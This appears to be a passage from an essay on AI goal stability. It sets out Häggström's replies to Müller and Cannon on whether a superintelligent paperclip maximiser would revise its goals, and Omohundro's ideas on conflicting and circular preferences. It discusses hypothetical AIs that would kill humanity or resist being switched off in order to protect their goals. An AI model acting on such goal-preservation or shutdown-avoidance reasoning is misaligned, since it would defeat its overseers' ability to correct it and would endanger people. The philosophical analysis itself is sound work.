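The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), whose argument Häggström quotes and criticises, also doubt that a superintelligent agent would stick to a goal such as making paperclips. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, from general intelligence, which covers every important kind of thinking. They argue that if a superintelligent agent greatly exceeds people in general intelligence, it must also be better at ethical reasoning. It could then reflect on its goal and realise that killing everyone to make paperclips would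 be wrong.

Someone who denies this, according to Müller and Cannon, has to choose between four claims about such an agent. Häggström answers each:

| Possible claim | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligent agent can think about anything that people can |
| It can reflect on them but wouldn't | Uncertain, and it may depend on the agent's design |
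| It would never revise its goals after reflection | Nearly true, apart from special situations that involve other agents |
| It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones | False, because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve |

Häggström thinks it is nearly true that a capable agent will not revise its goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, can judge a new goal only by how many paperclips it would lead to.

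Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that an AI built to win at the board game Go would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. For an AI that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, including the number of wins, killing all humans has a utility of exactly zero, so the AI would be right to reject the claim.

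Müller and Cannon could say that "negative utility" should have a meaning that doesn't depend on the AI's goal. Häggström considers several such meanings, including a larger number of violations of the Ten Commandments. But the AI might accept that killing everyone would increase the number of violations and still not care. It would care if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them. Häggström admits that the possibility of moral realism leaves some issues unsettled, but he still thinks the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence is worth taking seriously.

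Häggström's account of goal revision has a gap when the goal is impossible. Suppose an agent that wants only a perpetual motion machine is certain that it will never have one, and it wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. By Häggström's standard, it should ask which goal would lead to more perpetual motion machines. Neither would lead to any, so the comparison that protects the goal of making paperclips doesn't protect this one. It also gives the agent no reason to prefer ecosystems to paperclips as a replacement. If ethical reasoning can motivate an agent even slightly, as Müller and Cannon seem to believe, the agent would have no competing motive here. If it can't, the agent's choice will depend on how it breaks ties.

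Häggström explains why people give up on impossible projects without supposing that reflection can do more than this. He thinks people lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any, and so they try one aim after another until something suits them. A woman who stops trying to square the circle and takes up astronomy might discover that she had always wanted a hard problem to think about. In that case she has kept her final goal and changed only how she pursues it.

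### Goals that conflict with each other

An agent may also have several goals that are reachable separately but not together. Omohundro's chess robot might want to play checkers as well, and it can't spend the same hour on both. He expects a self-improving system to resolve such conflicts by weighting the goals in a single utility function. Suppose the robot's first hour of chess each day is worth 3, its first hour of checkers is worth 2, and each further hour of the same game is worth 1 less than the hour before. With three hours available, the robot does best with two hours of chess and one of checkers, for a total of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. It can keep both goals even though it can't play as much of both games as it would like.

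Circular preferences are harder to make consistent. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. If she starts in Chicago, she will drive to New York, then to Memphis, and then back to Chicago, having used fuel for no gain. No utility function can represent her preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York than Chicago, and Chicago than Memphis.

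Omohundro argues that competitors look for such weaknesses and exploit them. Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, but a self-improving AI can look for every possible weakness in itself. He expects it to remove them all if doing so doesn't take too many resources. A critic in the discussion of Arbital's entry uses circular preferences to make a related point about goal-content integrity. Even if an agent tries to preserve its preferences, it doesn't follow that it can become arbitrarily powerful while it has them.

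The condition about expense matters. Bostrom discusses incoherent beliefs, which also let a clever bookmaker arrange a set of bets that is certain to lose the agent money. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or has a policy of not betting, may lose very little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and may even gain by avoiding the effort of checking them all for consistency. The same seems true of preferences. Someone who can't afford to leave Chicago will never drive in circles between the three cities, however she ranks them.

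Even an agent that wants to remove a circle from its preferences has to decide which preference to drop. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, dropping any one of these preferences would leave it with a consistent ranking, but its favourite city would depend on which one it dropped. Its present preferences can't settle which change is best, because they are circular.
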